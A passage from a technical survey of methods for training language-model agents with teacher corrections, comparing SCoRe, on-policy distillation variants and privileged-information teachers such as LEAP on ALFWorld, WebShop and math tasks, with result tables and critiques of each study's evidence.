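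Unlike a takeover, SCoRe removes the error from the history, so it trains the student to avoid the error but not to recover from it. In the kitchen example, the teacher would replace picking up the bowl with picking up the mug, so the data would contain no example of taking a bowl out of the microwave. SCoRe also needs an environment that can return to the point before the error, which is easy with searches and short programs but may be hard elsewhere.

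SCoRe also trains on the student's own steps. Doing this nearly wiped out the gain for Lauffer and colleagues' 32B student, and the SCoRe paper doesn't test why it works better in SCoRe. Part of the reason may be that the teacher replaced the steps it found wrong, and that the runs are much shorter than those of software agents.

#### What the teacher sees

The first prompt gives the teacher the reference answer and instructs it to compare the student's final answer with it, find the wrong step and suggest a correction. The second prompt is for writing the replacement step. It contains the question, the earlier steps, the wrong step and an analysis of the failure, but has no field for the reference answer.

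That separation is weak, because the analysis comes from a model that has just read the answer. In one example, the question is what award the performer of "Smoke on the Water" earned, and the reference answer is the Rock and Roll Hall of Fame. The student had named a different award. In the replacement step, the teacher named the Hall of Fame and searched for it, so the student only had to repeat the name.

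#### Results and costs

The table gives average scores on four sets of math problems and four sets of questions that require searching. The teacher was a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. GRPO and ARPO are reinforcement learning algorithms that start each run from the beginning of the task.

| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 43.0 | 38.3 | 37.3 |
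| SCoRe, supervised training only | 46.1 | 42.0 | 40.1 |
| Behavior cloning, then GRPO | 48.2 | 41.5 | 41.5 |
| Behavior cloning, then ARPO | 49.2 | 43.4 | 45.6 |
| SCoRe with reinforcement learning | 52.3 | 46.7 | 47.5 |

The supervised stage alone beat cloning by about three to four points with every student. With the 7B student, it beat cloning on all eight benchmarks, so the average gain doesn't depend on a single benchmark. Both methods used the same total number of training tasks, but this doesn't equalize the resources they need, since SCoRe requires student runs and reviews, while cloning requires complete teacher runs.

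Lyu and colleagues report that a correction takes an average of 811 tokens for mathematics and 1,260 for search, counting the teacher's input and output. When a task needs two corrections, the figures rise to 1,275 and 2,046. Most tasks that need any correction need only one. The paper gives no token count for a full teacher run, so it is unclear how many tokens SCoRe saves.

Reinforcement learning brought a larger gain, raising the 7B student's score from 46.1 to 52.3, just above its teacher's 51.1. In this training, the student starts from the step where it first went wrong, with the correct earlier steps provided. It earns the full reward for a correct final answer. Otherwise, it earns 0.5 for repeating the teacher's correction, or 0.1 for a valid step that differs from the original error.

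Starting each run from the beginning of the task lowered the result to 48.4. Removing the partial rewards lowered it to 49.7, but nearly two-thirds of that drop came from two competition tests with 30 problems each, so the value of rewarding the teacher's correction is uncertain. The comparison with GRPO and ARPO is also rough, because Lyu and colleagues took most of those scores from an earlier paper.

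#### Tasks that five corrections did not solve

Lyu and colleagues call a task "hard to teach" if the student still fails after five corrections. They leave these tasks out of supervised training but use some of them in reinforcement learning, where the student can look for its own solution. They set aside 200 of the hard-to-teach tasks for testing. After supervised training, the student solved 17.3% of the mathematics tasks and 20.4% of the search tasks in this test set. After reinforcement learning, it solved 24.3% and 26.3%.

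The student started at 0% because Lyu and colleagues had selected tasks it failed. Some of its later successes could therefore be luck, and the paper doesn't report how often the original student would succeed on a fresh attempt. Lyu and colleagues read 50 cases that became solvable after reinforcement learning and attributed only 12% to unstable output, such as a badly formatted tool call that was correct the next time. In most of the others, the student had improved its method, for example by checking an answer before submitting it.

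The paper also derives a bound of H × ε on the student's extra cost, compared with u × H × ε for DAgger. But the proof counts each wrong action as a cost of 1, so it leaves out any lasting damage, which u measures. It also assumes that the student already has a low error rate in its own states. Lyu and colleagues describe the result as conditional.

### Does later success confirm a correction?

Lyu and colleagues argue that DAgger relies completely on the teacher, whereas SCoRe filters out the teacher's mistakes. They treat the student's later success on the task as indirect confirmation that the correction was right. They expect a weaker teacher to reduce the amount of usable data more than its quality, because most wrong corrections would lead to failure and be discarded.

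Success after a correction is some evidence that the correction was good, but it can also follow a poor one. The student may recover in a later step, or it may have succeeded without the correction, since a model that samples its actions can fail once and succeed on the next try. The correction may also give away the answer, as in the Hall of Fame example.

A run can also fail after a good correction, because the student still has to finish the task. In *Pass the Baton* (2026), the teacher takes over a reasoning problem for a few paragraphs when it would change direction and the student would carry on, then hands back control. These runs reached an accuracy of 43.6 with the teacher writing 28.5% of the text, compared with 60.6 when the teacher worked alone.

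Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the student succeeds 60% of the time after a good correction and 30% of the time after a poor one. If 80% of a strong teacher's corrections are good, then 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 54% of all corrections lead to success and so pass the check. The check raises the share of good corrections from 80% to 0.48/0.54 = 89%, but it also discards 40% of the good corrections.

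Now suppose only half of a weaker teacher's corrections are good. Then 45% pass, and 67% of those are good. The amount of data has fallen by a sixth, but the share of poor corrections in it has tripled, from 11% to 33%. In general,

odds that a kept correction is good = odds before the check × (success rate after good corrections ÷ success rate after poor ones).

Checking the outcome multiplies the odds that a correction is good by the same factor whatever the teacher's quality, so a worse teacher still produces worse data. Lyu and colleagues' reply holds only if students almost never succeed after a poor correction. They don't measure how often this happens or report an experiment with a weaker teacher.

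Keeping only successes also changes which states the student learns from. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* shows that filtering takeovers this way keeps each state in proportion to the teacher's chance of succeeding from it. If the teacher succeeds 90% of the time from one state and 10% from another, the first appears nine times as often among the kept takeovers, assuming the student reaches both equally often. Success rates varied widely in Lauffer and colleagues' data, where takeovers passed the tests 62.3% of the time on the main set of bugs but only 12% on a harder set added later.

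The student therefore gets the fewest examples where tasks are hardest. Some of those states may be impossible to recover from, so little is lost there. In others, the teacher may have taken a useful first step but failed later, and the check discards that step too. When the teacher sometimes succeeds from a state and sometimes fails, however, the check favors the actions that led to success.

*SteerDistill* (2026) is a method for agents whose weights are stored at lower precision. The teacher compares the student's run with a successful reference run and writes guidance at the point where they diverge. The student acts on the guidance, then continues without it. Corrections that the procedure has accepted stay in the training data even if the run still fails. This saves good steps from failed runs, but without a successful outcome to confirm that they were good.

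A better test of a correction would repeat the run several times from the same state, with and without the correction. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) uses a similar test for whole takeovers. It runs eight from each state and compares their success rate with the student's. The ALFWorld replays by He and colleagues come closer to testing single corrections, because they compare the same failed runs with and without the first mistake corrected. SCoRe accepts a correction after one success and doesn't check how often the student would have succeeded without it.

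## How reliable the teacher is in states it would not have reached

Whether a teacher stays reliable after a student's mistakes depends on what "reliable" means. A teacher can choose a wrong action with high confidence, or a correct action that the student cannot follow up.

### Four meanings of reliability

Let P(s, a, X) be the chance that a run succeeds if the agent takes action a in state s and X chooses every later action. One can ask four things about the teacher and its action a:

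1. Is the teacher confident? It is if it gives one action most of its probability.
2. Is the action right? It is if no other action has a higher P(s, a, X) when X is a perfect agent.
3. Does the action work if the teacher continues? It does if P(s, a, teacher) is high.
4. Does the action work if the student continues? It does if P(s, a, student) is higher than it would be with the student's own action.

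A label can pass the first three tests and fail the fourth. Suppose the bowl is in the microwave and the teacher's label is to take it out. The teacher assigns this action a probability of 95%, and the action is correct. When the teacher continues from there, it succeeds in 90% of runs. But the student hasn't learned that it must put the bowl down before it can pick up the mug, so it keeps repeating a command that has no effect until it runs out of turns. It succeeds in 5% of runs, the same as without the correction.

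Conversely, an action that wastes a few steps may help the student more than the best action if it leads back to a routine the student has learned.

Recoverability, the quantity in DAgger's guarantee, assumes that the teacher acts from then on, so it concerns the third test. A successful takeover by the teacher is also evidence on that test. In SCoRe the student continues instead, so a success there is evidence on the fourth test. The result of the fourth test changes as the student learns. For example, taking the bowl out becomes useful once the student can put it down. A label that fails the fourth test now may therefore still be worth teaching, especially along with labels for the next few turns.

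On-policy distillation uses the teacher's endorsement, the probability that the teacher gives to the tokens the student wrote, rather than using any of these four directly. Endorsement is misleading when the student takes a valid detour, such as walking to the mug on the shelf when the teacher prefers the one on the countertop. The teacher's low score marks a good step as wrong, and its label would send the student back.

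*SAGE-OPD* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that on-policy distillation is prone to this error because it compares the two models token by token. Two turns that make the same progress in different words can get very different scores. When the teacher judged whole turns instead, it most often found that the turn needed no correction.

### Why labels might get worse during a run

As a run goes on, the student's history looks less like the teacher's own runs. Language models also tend to continue a text the way it began, so a history full of bad reasoning may lower the quality of the teacher's next turn. If both effects weaken the teacher, its labels are worst after the student has made mistakes, when the student most needs good labels.

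Doubts about the teacher's reliability in states it would not have reached assume that unfamiliar states are difficult, but some are easy. For example, the teacher may never have put a bowl in the microwave by mistake, but taking one out is easy.

*On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*, which introduces a method called Guided-OPD, offers evidence for the argument. For each turn, the researchers computed the teacher's perplexity on the student's text, which is

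exp(−average log-probability per token).

A perplexity of 2 means the teacher gave the student's tokens a geometric mean probability of one half. Perplexity rose with the turn number during ordinary on-policy distillation, and the curve fell only slightly between training steps 100 and 200. The paper concludes that small errors accumulate and lead the run into states where the teacher is no longer reliable.

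By contrast, Gui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop, Where to Restart*, found that a 30B teacher's endorsement of a 4B student's turns hardly depended on the turn number. They studied 5,856 turns from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves the customers of a simulated shop by talking to them and calling tools. They measured endorsement by the average log-probability itself, so the two studies measure the same thing on different scales. The average rose by 0.07 over the first 13 turns, which lowers perplexity by about 7%.

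Gui and colleagues then tested whether endorsement depends on errors instead. In each of 267 failed tasks, they found the first turn where the agent's action departed from the benchmark's reference behavior, and aligned the runs at that turn. They adjusted each turn's score by subtracting the average for its turn number, which removed any general trend over the run. The adjusted scores were slightly positive before the first error, dropped at the error and stayed negative afterward.

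The paper says that endorsement can collapse abruptly, but the average drop after the first error was only 0.30 standard deviations. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a random turn from before the error outscores a random turn from after it just 58% of the time. A low score on a single turn is therefore poor evidence that an error has occurred. The analysis would also count a valid detour as an error, although it covers only failed tasks, which makes that less likely.

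### Whether the two measurements conflict

Average perplexity can rise gradually even if endorsement drops suddenly in individual runs. Suppose the teacher's score is −0.6 in every run until the first error and −0.9 afterward. If 20% of runs contain an error by turn 3 and 80% by turn 15, the average falls from −0.66 to −0.84, though no single run declines gradually. Successful runs also end early, so the late turns come from runs that were going badly anyway. Guided-OPD does not line up its runs by first error, so its curve is consistent with either a slow decline or sudden drops.

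This doesn't fully resolve the disagreement, because the average in the customer-service runs stayed flat. The studies also differ in their tasks, their students and the text the teacher is given. Gui and colleagues point out that the Qwen3 prompt format deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so their teacher was never given much of the student's writing at once. Within a single turn, where the teacher was given the student's reasoning, its predictions moved closer to the student's, and the divergence per token fell from a peak of 0.62 to 0.37 by the end.

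*State-OPD* (2026) tests the effect of including the student's earlier reasoning in the teacher's prompt. It scores the same ALFWorld responses twice, once with all of that reasoning in the prompt and once with only the task, the actions and the observations. As the run went on, the divergence between teacher and student fell when the reasoning was included and rose when it was left out.

The direction of the trend can depend on how much of the student's reasoning the teacher reads. Guided-OPD's prompts list only recent observations and actions, so its rising perplexity matches the *State-OPD* result for prompts that leave out the student's reasoning. This doesn't explain the flat average in the customer-service runs, which may come from the task.

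### What a low score means

In all of these measurements, a low score may mean that the student made a mistake, which the teacher is there to detect, but it may also mean that the teacher has no good answer in that state.

Suppose the student writes "heat" while the bowl is in the microwave, and the teacher gives "heat" a probability of 2%. If the teacher gives "take" 90%, the low score for "heat" is a useful correction. If it gives each of 50 commands 2%, it offers no guidance. Its perplexity on "heat" is 50 in both cases. The teacher's confidence would distinguish them, but it would not show whether an action given 90% is wrong. Checking that requires continuing the run from that state.

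#### When the teacher continues

*State-OPD* took 32 unfinished states from each third of a 4B student's ALFWorld runs, restored the game at each state, and had a 32B teacher play on four times, for up to 30 more turns each time. It ran the whole test both with and without the student's earlier reasoning in the prompt.

| Student's turn | Teacher succeeds, reasoning shown | Teacher succeeds, reasoning hidden | Difference in points (95% interval) |
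|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 15% | 16% | 0.8 (−4.8 to 6.9) |
| 11–20 | 18% | 21% | 3.1 (−9.5 to 17.7) |
| 21–30 | 10% | 30% | 20.3 (5.5 to 37.1) |

In the last third, the teacher succeeded three times as often when it couldn't see the student's reasoning. The household was in the same state in both versions, so the student's text caused the drop. With a weaker, 0.6B student, hiding the reasoning raised the teacher's success rate by 12 to 14 points at every stage.

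This supports only part of the argument that labels get worse. Bad reasoning in the history makes the teacher perform worse, but once the researchers removed it, the teacher did no worse from late states than from early ones. The comparison between late and early states is less reliable, because the late states come from different tasks and different points in the game. The teacher's success rates are also low throughout. It solves 38% to 46% of ALFWorld tasks when it starts them itself, though the tasks a student has left unfinished are probably harder than average.

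The result also shows that agreement between the teacher and the student can be misleading. When the prompt included the student's reasoning, the teacher agreed with the student more in late turns, where the teacher was least able to finish the task. A small divergence between them can mean either that the student has learned to act like the teacher or that the teacher has begun to follow the student.

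#### When the student continues

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *UOPD*, tested the effect of correcting a single action. An untrained 3B student played ALFWorld tasks, and a 7B teacher scored each turn by the average probability it gave the student's tokens. They marked the lowest-scoring quarter of turns, those below about 30%. They then replayed 93 runs up to the first marked turn, replaced the student's action there with the teacher's, and let the student continue alone. The student solved 24 of the 93 tasks, compared with 13 without help and 15 when the teacher acted once at a random turn.

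Here a low score marked turns where the teacher could help. But part of the advantage over correcting a random turn may come from timing, because an earlier correction leaves the student more turns to use it. A quarter of all turns count as low, so the first one probably comes early, while a random turn in these long runs falls near the middle on average.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher–Student Gaps Are Not Enough*, got a much less favorable result with a 1.7B student and a 32B teacher. They used two text-based benchmarks, ScienceWorld, which consists of elementary-school science experiments, and WebShop, a simulated online store where the agent must buy a product that fits a request. At each sampled state they ran three kinds of continuation, five times each:

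- the student's action, with the student continuing
- the teacher's action, with the student continuing
- the teacher's action, with the teacher continuing

An action counted as working if at least three of the five runs succeeded, and as failing if at most one did. The table covers the states where the two models' token probabilities differed most. A state can appear in more than one row.

| Result | ScienceWorld (172 states) | WebShop (73 states) |
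|---|---|---|
| Student succeeds only after the teacher's action | 9 | 9 |
| Student succeeds only after its own action | 4 | 14 |
| Student succeeds after either action | 2 | 7 |
| After the teacher's action, the teacher succeeds but the student fails | 26 | 19 |

Over both benchmarks, the teacher's action rescued the student 18 times and harmed it 18 times. In 45 of the 245 states (18%), the teacher had a repair that only it could finish, as in the example of the student left holding the bowl. This was more common than rescue and harm combined.

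With only five runs per action, some of these counts are due to luck. If both actions gave the student a 40% chance of success and the runs were independent, about 11% of states would still look like rescues and another 11% like harm. The rescues on WebShop, at 12%, could therefore be mostly luck, but the cases of harm, at 19%, are harder to explain that way.

States in which either action worked are the clearest sign of valid detours. They were rare on ScienceWorld, but this 1.7B student seldom succeeds there whatever it does, so the test was unlikely to find many.

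The two studies of student continuations may disagree because their teachers differ. The 7B teacher had trained on ALFWorld by reinforcement learning and solved 97% of its familiar tasks. The 32B teacher had no special training and solved 28% of ScienceWorld tasks and 48% of WebShop tasks from the start. A low score from a specialist is more likely to mean that the student is wrong than a low score from a teacher without special training. Neither study compares different teachers on the same states, so this explanation is untested.

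### Hiding the student's earlier reasoning

During training, *State-OPD* applies the remedy that the continuation experiment suggests. The student still reads its whole history when it acts, but the teacher scores the student's new turn after reading only the task, the earlier actions and the observations.

The paper proves that hiding the student's reasoning from the teacher loses no information about the environment, provided that the environment responds only to actions, as the kitchen does, and reports everything it returns. But the reasoning can contain the student's plan, and without it the teacher may find it harder to recognize that a walk to the shelf is a valid detour.

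*State-OPD* combines this with a second change. In states where the student's next tokens are most uncertain, the student writes several alternative turns. The teacher scores them all, but the environment carries out only one. The table separates the two changes for a 4B student in ALFWorld.

| Training | Average success on familiar and new households |
|---|---|
| Ordinary on-policy distillation | 32.4% |
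| Extra turns only | 35.4% |
| Hidden reasoning only | 41.7% |
| Both | 44.6% |

Hiding the reasoning added about nine points whether or not the student wrote extra turns. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the figures don't show how much the result varies between runs.

The trained student also got stuck far less often. After ordinary distillation, 4.3% of failed actions were followed by at least eight more identical failures in a row, compared with 0.07% after *State-OPD*. This fits the idea that a teacher that reads the student's reasoning begins to favor the student's bad habits.

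The benefit was much smaller elsewhere. On ScienceWorld, the full method made no clear difference with either a 1.7B or a 4B student, and on WebShop it improved the 4B student's result by only three points.

### Stopping early and restarting

If the teacher's scores are unreliable after an error, training can leave out the turns that follow it. Gui and colleagues' method, STRIDE, adds up the teacher's average log-probability for each turn and ends the run when the total falls below a threshold. Training still includes the turn that brings the total below the threshold, so the student learns to avoid it.

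This alone would give the student little practice in the later parts of a task, so STRIDE saves the opening of each run, up to the first turn that scores below a quality limit. The next attempt at the same task starts from the lowest-scoring turn in that opening. As the student improves on early turns, the starting point moves later.

| Training on the shop tasks | Tasks solved | Speed compared with full runs |
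|---|---|---|
| Full runs | 47.7% | 1× |
| First five turns only | 43.4% | 2.7× |
| Stop at −1 | 36.8% | 4.4× |
| Stop at −1, with restarts | 47.5% | 3.7× |
| Stop at −2 | 45.1% | 2.9× |
| Stop at −2, with restarts | 48.3% | 2.3× |

The threshold works largely as a limit on length, although Gui and colleagues present it as a detector of errors. Log-probabilities are never positive, so their running total falls even on good turns. In their data, the student's tokens averaged roughly −0.7. At that rate, a run with no errors crosses the threshold of −2 on its third turn. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that a run covers a roughly fixed number of turns before it stops.

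The results are therefore weak evidence about whether labels after the first error are harmful. They do show that a student doesn't need most of those labels if it restarts at later points. With an 8B student, the best setting beat full runs by 67.3% to 62.5% on shop tasks and by 94.1% to 88.2% on telephone-support tasks.

Without the quality limit on saved openings, the student restarted from states that already contained a mistake, the new runs stopped almost at once, and performance collapsed. But keeping only clean openings removes most of the states in which the student could learn to recover, and relabeling is meant to supply those states.

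Other methods favor early turns without looking for errors. TurnOPD runs occasional full-length tests to estimate how deep into a run the teacher's signal is useful, and limits the other runs to that depth. ReOPD, as Gui and colleagues describe it, replays the start of recorded teacher runs, has the student write a single step, and gives later steps less weight. In their comparison, TurnOPD solved 43.4% of the shop tasks, the same as stopping every run after five turns. In the *State-OPD* comparison, TurnOPD scored slightly above ordinary distillation with a 1.7B student and slightly below it with a 4B student.

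### Teacher turns early in training

Guided-OPD tries to keep the student from drifting in the first place. As in DAgger, the teacher takes each turn with probability β. At training step t, β is

½ × [1 + cos(πt / D)],

where D is 80% of all training steps. It starts at 1, reaches one half midway through this period and is 0 for the last fifth of training, when the student acts alone. The student learns from the teacher's scores on its own turns and imitates the teacher's turns directly.

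Compared with ordinary distillation, Guided-OPD with a 30B teacher raised average success across ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop from 16.1% to 19.9% for a 1.7B student and from 21.1% to 25.4% for a 4B student.

The teacher had to withdraw for the student to complete more tasks than with ordinary distillation. When the researchers held β at 25%, 50% or 75% throughout, the 1.7B student earned only more partial credit. They suggest that a student that always has help never learns to recover on its own. Li and colleagues' software agents did improve with a teacher that kept taking 60% of the turns, but those students also received a label on each of their own turns.

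Other groups found smaller gains from Guided-OPD. In the *State-OPD* comparison, the method raised the 1.7B student's average from 18.9% to 20.4% but lowered the 4B student's from 26.1% to 25.2%. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found improvements of about one to six points. The largest, on WebShop, varied by nearly ten points between training runs.

### Choosing which turns to correct

A teacher can also step in only where its help seems useful. In UOPD, the student proposes an action, and the teacher replaces it if the probability it gives that action is among the lowest in recent runs. Zhang, Xu and colleagues call this intervening when the teacher is uncertain, but the probability can equally be low because the teacher is certain of another action. As a 3B student trained, the share of replaced actions fell from 30% to 5%. The choice of turns mattered more than the amount of help. In new ALFWorld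 households, the student solved 88.8% of tasks, compared with 85.3% after ordinary distillation and 83.8% when the teacher stepped in at random turns.

SAGE-OPD keeps the student's actions and changes how much each turn counts in training. The teacher uses the turn and the environment's response to classify the turn as needing no correction, weak correction or strong correction, which gives it a weight of 0, 0.5 or 1. An action that the environment rejects automatically gets a weight of 1. The method multiplies this weight by the teacher's confidence, measured as the average probability of its most likely next token.

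Zhou and colleagues tested the parts of SAGE-OPD with four student-teacher pairs. Average success in new ALFWorld households was 65.5% with ordinary distillation, 68.8% with the teacher's verdicts alone, and 69.2% with the full method, which also rescales the weights. Adding the teacher's confidence, the first of the four meanings of reliability, to its verdicts thus raised average success by only 0.4 percentage points. Results differed widely between pairs. With the 1.7B student and the 32B teacher, the verdicts alone reached 79.1%, while the full method reached 73.9%, below the 74.9% of ordinary distillation.

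OG-OPD, the method of Zhang, Liu and colleagues, uses the fourth meaning directly. It gives less weight to turns where the two models differ more than they did at the start of the run. It also picks at most one turn per run where the difference is large and has just increased, and tests the teacher's action there. The student continues once from its own action and once from the teacher's. If only the continuation from the teacher's action succeeds, OG-OPD gives the turn extra weight. The student still trains on the teacher's scores for its original action, not on the teacher's replacement action.

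| Training | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary on-policy distillation | 13.0% | 28.0% |
| Lower weight for large differences | 3.8% | 32.0% |
| The same, plus extra weight without a test | 14.9% | 35.0% |
| The same, plus extra weight after a successful test | 16.6% | 45.7% |

These are averages over three training runs. Lowering the weight of large differences badly hurt performance on ScienceWorld, which suggests that many of them were corrections the student needed. The test itself added nearly 11 points on WebShop and less than 2 on ScienceWorld. A test helps more where the teacher's advice is more often bad for the student, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues connect the difference in gains to their earlier counts, in which the teacher's action did harm more often than good on WebShop but not on ScienceWorld.

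A single pair of runs is a noisy test, for the same reason that one later success doesn't confirm a correction in SCoRe. The test also requires an environment that can return to an earlier state, and it made training take 1.4 to 1.5 times as long. The size of the gain on WebShop is surprising because fewer than 1% of turns received extra weight, and the paper doesn't explain in detail how so few turns produced it.

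## What hidden information adds to a teacher's corrections

Suppose a student has opened six drawers without finding the mug and has also shut a bowl in the microwave. A teacher given only the student's history also lacks the mug's location, so it has to continue the search as well as undo the mistake.

Choudhury and Sodhi explain that when part of the environment is hidden, the best action is usually too hard to compute, because it depends on everything the agent has observed and what that implies about the hidden part. A teacher given the hidden information only has to plan from a known state. If that information shows that the mug is on the shelf, the teacher can direct the student to empty the microwave and ignore the other drawers.

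Reading the student's faulty reasoning can still mislead a teacher that has extra information, as *State-OPD* found, and some mistakes can't be undone whatever the teacher knows.

### Kinds of privileged information

| What the teacher sees | Example |
|---|---|
| Hidden state | The mug is on the shelf |
| Final answer | The angle is 45° |
| Worked solution | A full derivation of the 45° angle |
| Tests | The unit tests that a patch must pass |
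| Another agent's successful actions | A recorded run that finds, heats and puts away the mug |
| Later events in the student's own run | The student's command had no effect |

Hidden state helps most directly after a mistake, because it describes the household as the student has left it. A final answer or a worked solution stays the same whatever the student has done, so it can reveal that a step is wrong without showing how to recover. Tests define success but often don't identify the faulty step. Another agent's actions come from a different history, so like any reference trajectory, they may not show how to recover from the student's mistake.

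Later events are privileged in a weaker sense, because the student also receives them, but only after it has chosen its action. Collecting them takes little effort because the run has already happened.

*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of methods in which a model teaches itself, also lists partial forms of hidden information, such as a plan with the values left out, a list of grading criteria, or a strong model's actions without its reasoning. It also reports that the same information can help one model and harm another. In one comparison, it helped models trained to follow instructions but lowered the scores of models trained to reason at length by up to 17% in relative terms.

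### LEAP

Robotics researchers had long used teachers that know the full state of a simulation to train students that have only their sensors. In October 2024, Choudhury and Sodhi gave the idea its first full treatment for language-model agents. Their method, LEAP (Learning from Experts with Access to Privilege), has five steps:

1. The student clones the benchmark's recorded demonstrations. GPT-4o has added a written reason to each action.
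2. The student attempts the training tasks by itself.
3. For each failed run, GPT-4o reads the run and the privileged information, and writes better reasons and actions.
4. As in DAgger, the student trains on the data from all rounds so far.
5. The process repeats, and the researchers keep the student that does best in validation.

GPT-4o received different privileged information for each benchmark. In ALFWorld, it received the objects the task needed, their locations and an efficient sequence of actions. In WebShop, it received the attributes and options the product should have, the price limit and the name of one suitable product. The third benchmark was InterCode, in which an agent works on files by typing Bash commands. The paper lists both the correct code and its unit tests as privileged information for InterCode when describing the method, but mentions only the correct command when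 describing the experiment.

In one training example, the student looks for a cell phone by opening every drawer in turn. GPT-4o has been given the phone's location, a desk, but its prompt forbids it to reveal this. It therefore writes that phones are often on desks and that searching desks is faster. Before training on such corrections, the student looked for a watch by checking the shelves one by one. Afterward, it checked a side table and then a dresser.

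GPT-4o's prompt also contained the whole failed run, including everything after the step it was correcting. When it corrected the third turn, it could see that the student spent the rest of the run opening drawers. LEAP's teacher therefore had hindsight as well as the hidden state. The paper reports no experiment in which the teacher lacked the later part of the run, so it is unclear how much the hindsight contributed.

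#### Gains and dips

| Benchmark | Student | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, new households (% solved) | Llama 3 8B | 65.7 | 91.0 | 83.6 | 91.8 |
| ALFWorld, familiar households (% solved) | Llama 3 8B | 68.6 | 96.4 | 90.0 | 94.2 |
| WebShop (score out of 100) | Llama 3 8B | 29.4 | 51.8 | 61.8 | slightly lower |
| InterCode (% solved) | Llama 3.1 8B | 41.4 | 49.9 | – | – |
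| InterCode (% solved) | Llama 3.1 70B | 60.3 | 71.8 | – | – |

The WebShop figures are not success rates, because the score gives partial credit for a product that meets some of the requirements.

In ALFWorld, nearly all of the gain came in the first round. The student then solved ten fewer of the 134 tasks in new households after the second round, and eleven more after the third. Most of the drop was in heating tasks and tasks that involve looking at an object under a lamp. Each type has only about 20 tasks, so a few changed results move the percentages a lot. Such drops are a reason to choose the final student by validation, as LEAP does, rather than take the last one.

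#### Three ways to train on a correction

Choudhury and Sodhi also compared three training objectives on one round of corrections in ALFWorld. Supervised training on the corrections produced the 91.0% in the table. Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the teacher's action more likely relative to the student's own, while keeping the model close to its previous version. It reached only 71.6%. KTO, a related method that doesn't need paired examples, reached 88.1% when it learned from the corrections alone.

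Their explanation is that supervised training treats the correction as better than every alternative, while DPO only treats it as better than what the student did. But supervised training used a learning rate 60 times that of the other two objectives, so part of its lead may come from larger updates. The learning rate can't explain why KTO beat DPO, since both used the same one.

LEAP's models are long out of date, but its use of a privileged teacher is now common. Unlike in LEAP, the teacher in much of the work from 2026 is a copy of the student, so its only advantage is its information. It also scores the student's tokens instead of writing corrections.

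### Information or capability

GPT-4o was both stronger and better informed than the student. To see how much its strength mattered, Choudhury and Sodhi had Llama 3 8B correct its own failed runs with the hidden state in its prompt. Its success rate in new households rose from 65.7% to 82.1% after one round and 91.8% after two. The 91.8% matches the best result with GPT-4o as the teacher, although GPT-4o got the student to 91.0% in one round.

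In ALFWorld, then, most of the benefit of the teacher's corrections seems to come from the hidden information. A test with GPT-4o as the teacher also suggests this. When its prompt had it use the least hidden information, one round brought the student to only 73.1%.

ALFWorld's privileged information is unusually complete because it includes a list of actions that solve the task. Choudhury and Sodhi warn that other environments may need a strong teacher to work out the right action from the hidden facts. They also note that a model that starts too weak may not improve at all. Llama 3 8B solved 0.7% of the ALFWorld tasks before any training. It began teaching itself only after being trained to imitate demonstrations with reasons written by GPT-4o, so a stronger model had already helped it.

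### Recovery from failed solutions

A more direct test gives one model the same failed attempt with and without extra information. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026) ran this test on mathematics problems with two Qwen3 models in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*. They took solutions that had ended in a wrong answer or run out of space, and cut each one off after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length. Each model then continued from the cut four times with the extra information and four times without it. The table shows how often it reached the correct answer.

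| What the model saw besides the problem and the partial solution | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37% | 50% |
| The teacher's prompt with an empty space for the solution | 37% | 41% |
| A solution to a different problem | 32% | 37% |
| The correct solution with the answer removed | 59% | 57% |
| The final answer only | 61% | 59% |
| The correct solution, including the answer | 77% | 67% |

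In the controls, neither an empty prompt nor an unrelated solution helped, so the content of the reference solution matters. When the 1.7B model continued partial solutions that had originally ended correctly, it succeeded 95% of the time without the reference solution and 99% with it. The reference solution therefore made a large difference only after the model had gone wrong.

The benefit looks smaller for the 4B model, at 17 points versus 40 for the smaller model. This is partly because the teacher's prompt itself lowered the 4B model's success rate by nine points. Compared with the empty prompt, the full solution added 26 points. The two columns also aren't directly comparable, because each model continued its own failures, and the problems a larger model fails are likely to be harder.

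It is less clear how much of the benefit came from better reasoning. Hossain and colleagues counted a continuation as a recovery if its last marked answer was correct, so a model that had read the answer could copy it without repairing the solution. Removing the marked answer didn't always prevent this, because the answer sometimes appeared elsewhere in the text. On problems where the answer appeared nowhere else, the remaining solution raised the 1.7B model's success rate by 13 points over no help and the 4B model's by only one point.

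This experiment tested single-answer reasoning, not agents. The model's earlier text may mislead it, but it has no actions to undo, such as putting a bowl in a microwave or deleting a file. The result supports the idea that a reference helps a model recover from a bad start, but the effect may be much larger or smaller for an agent.

#### What reaches the student

A teacher that recovers more often doesn't always produce a better student. In the recovery test, the teacher scored 8 to 16 points higher with the full solution than with the answer alone. *Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (2026) found a much smaller difference when it trained a 4B model with three versions of the teacher's information. On the AIME 2024 competition, the student scored 77.3% when the teacher saw the worked solution and the answer, 76.8% when it saw only the answer, and 76.9% when it saw the answer and another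 model's unchecked reasoning.

*Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) points out that a worked solution can also affect a teacher in ways unrelated to the facts it contains, such as changing its notation, its style and when it stops writing. Hossain and colleagues cite that paper's finding that even the solution to a different problem can provide useful training. Although an unrelated solution didn't help the models recover, it could still be useful for training because a student may benefit from learning a better way of writing solutions.

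*How Much Does the Hint Matter?* (Yu and Gorlla, 2026) tests the content of the hint separately from its position. The student is a 20B model that solves finance problems. When it fails, a copy of it that can see the answer finds the first wrong step and writes a short hint about it. The student restarts just before that step and trains to match a copy that has read the hint.

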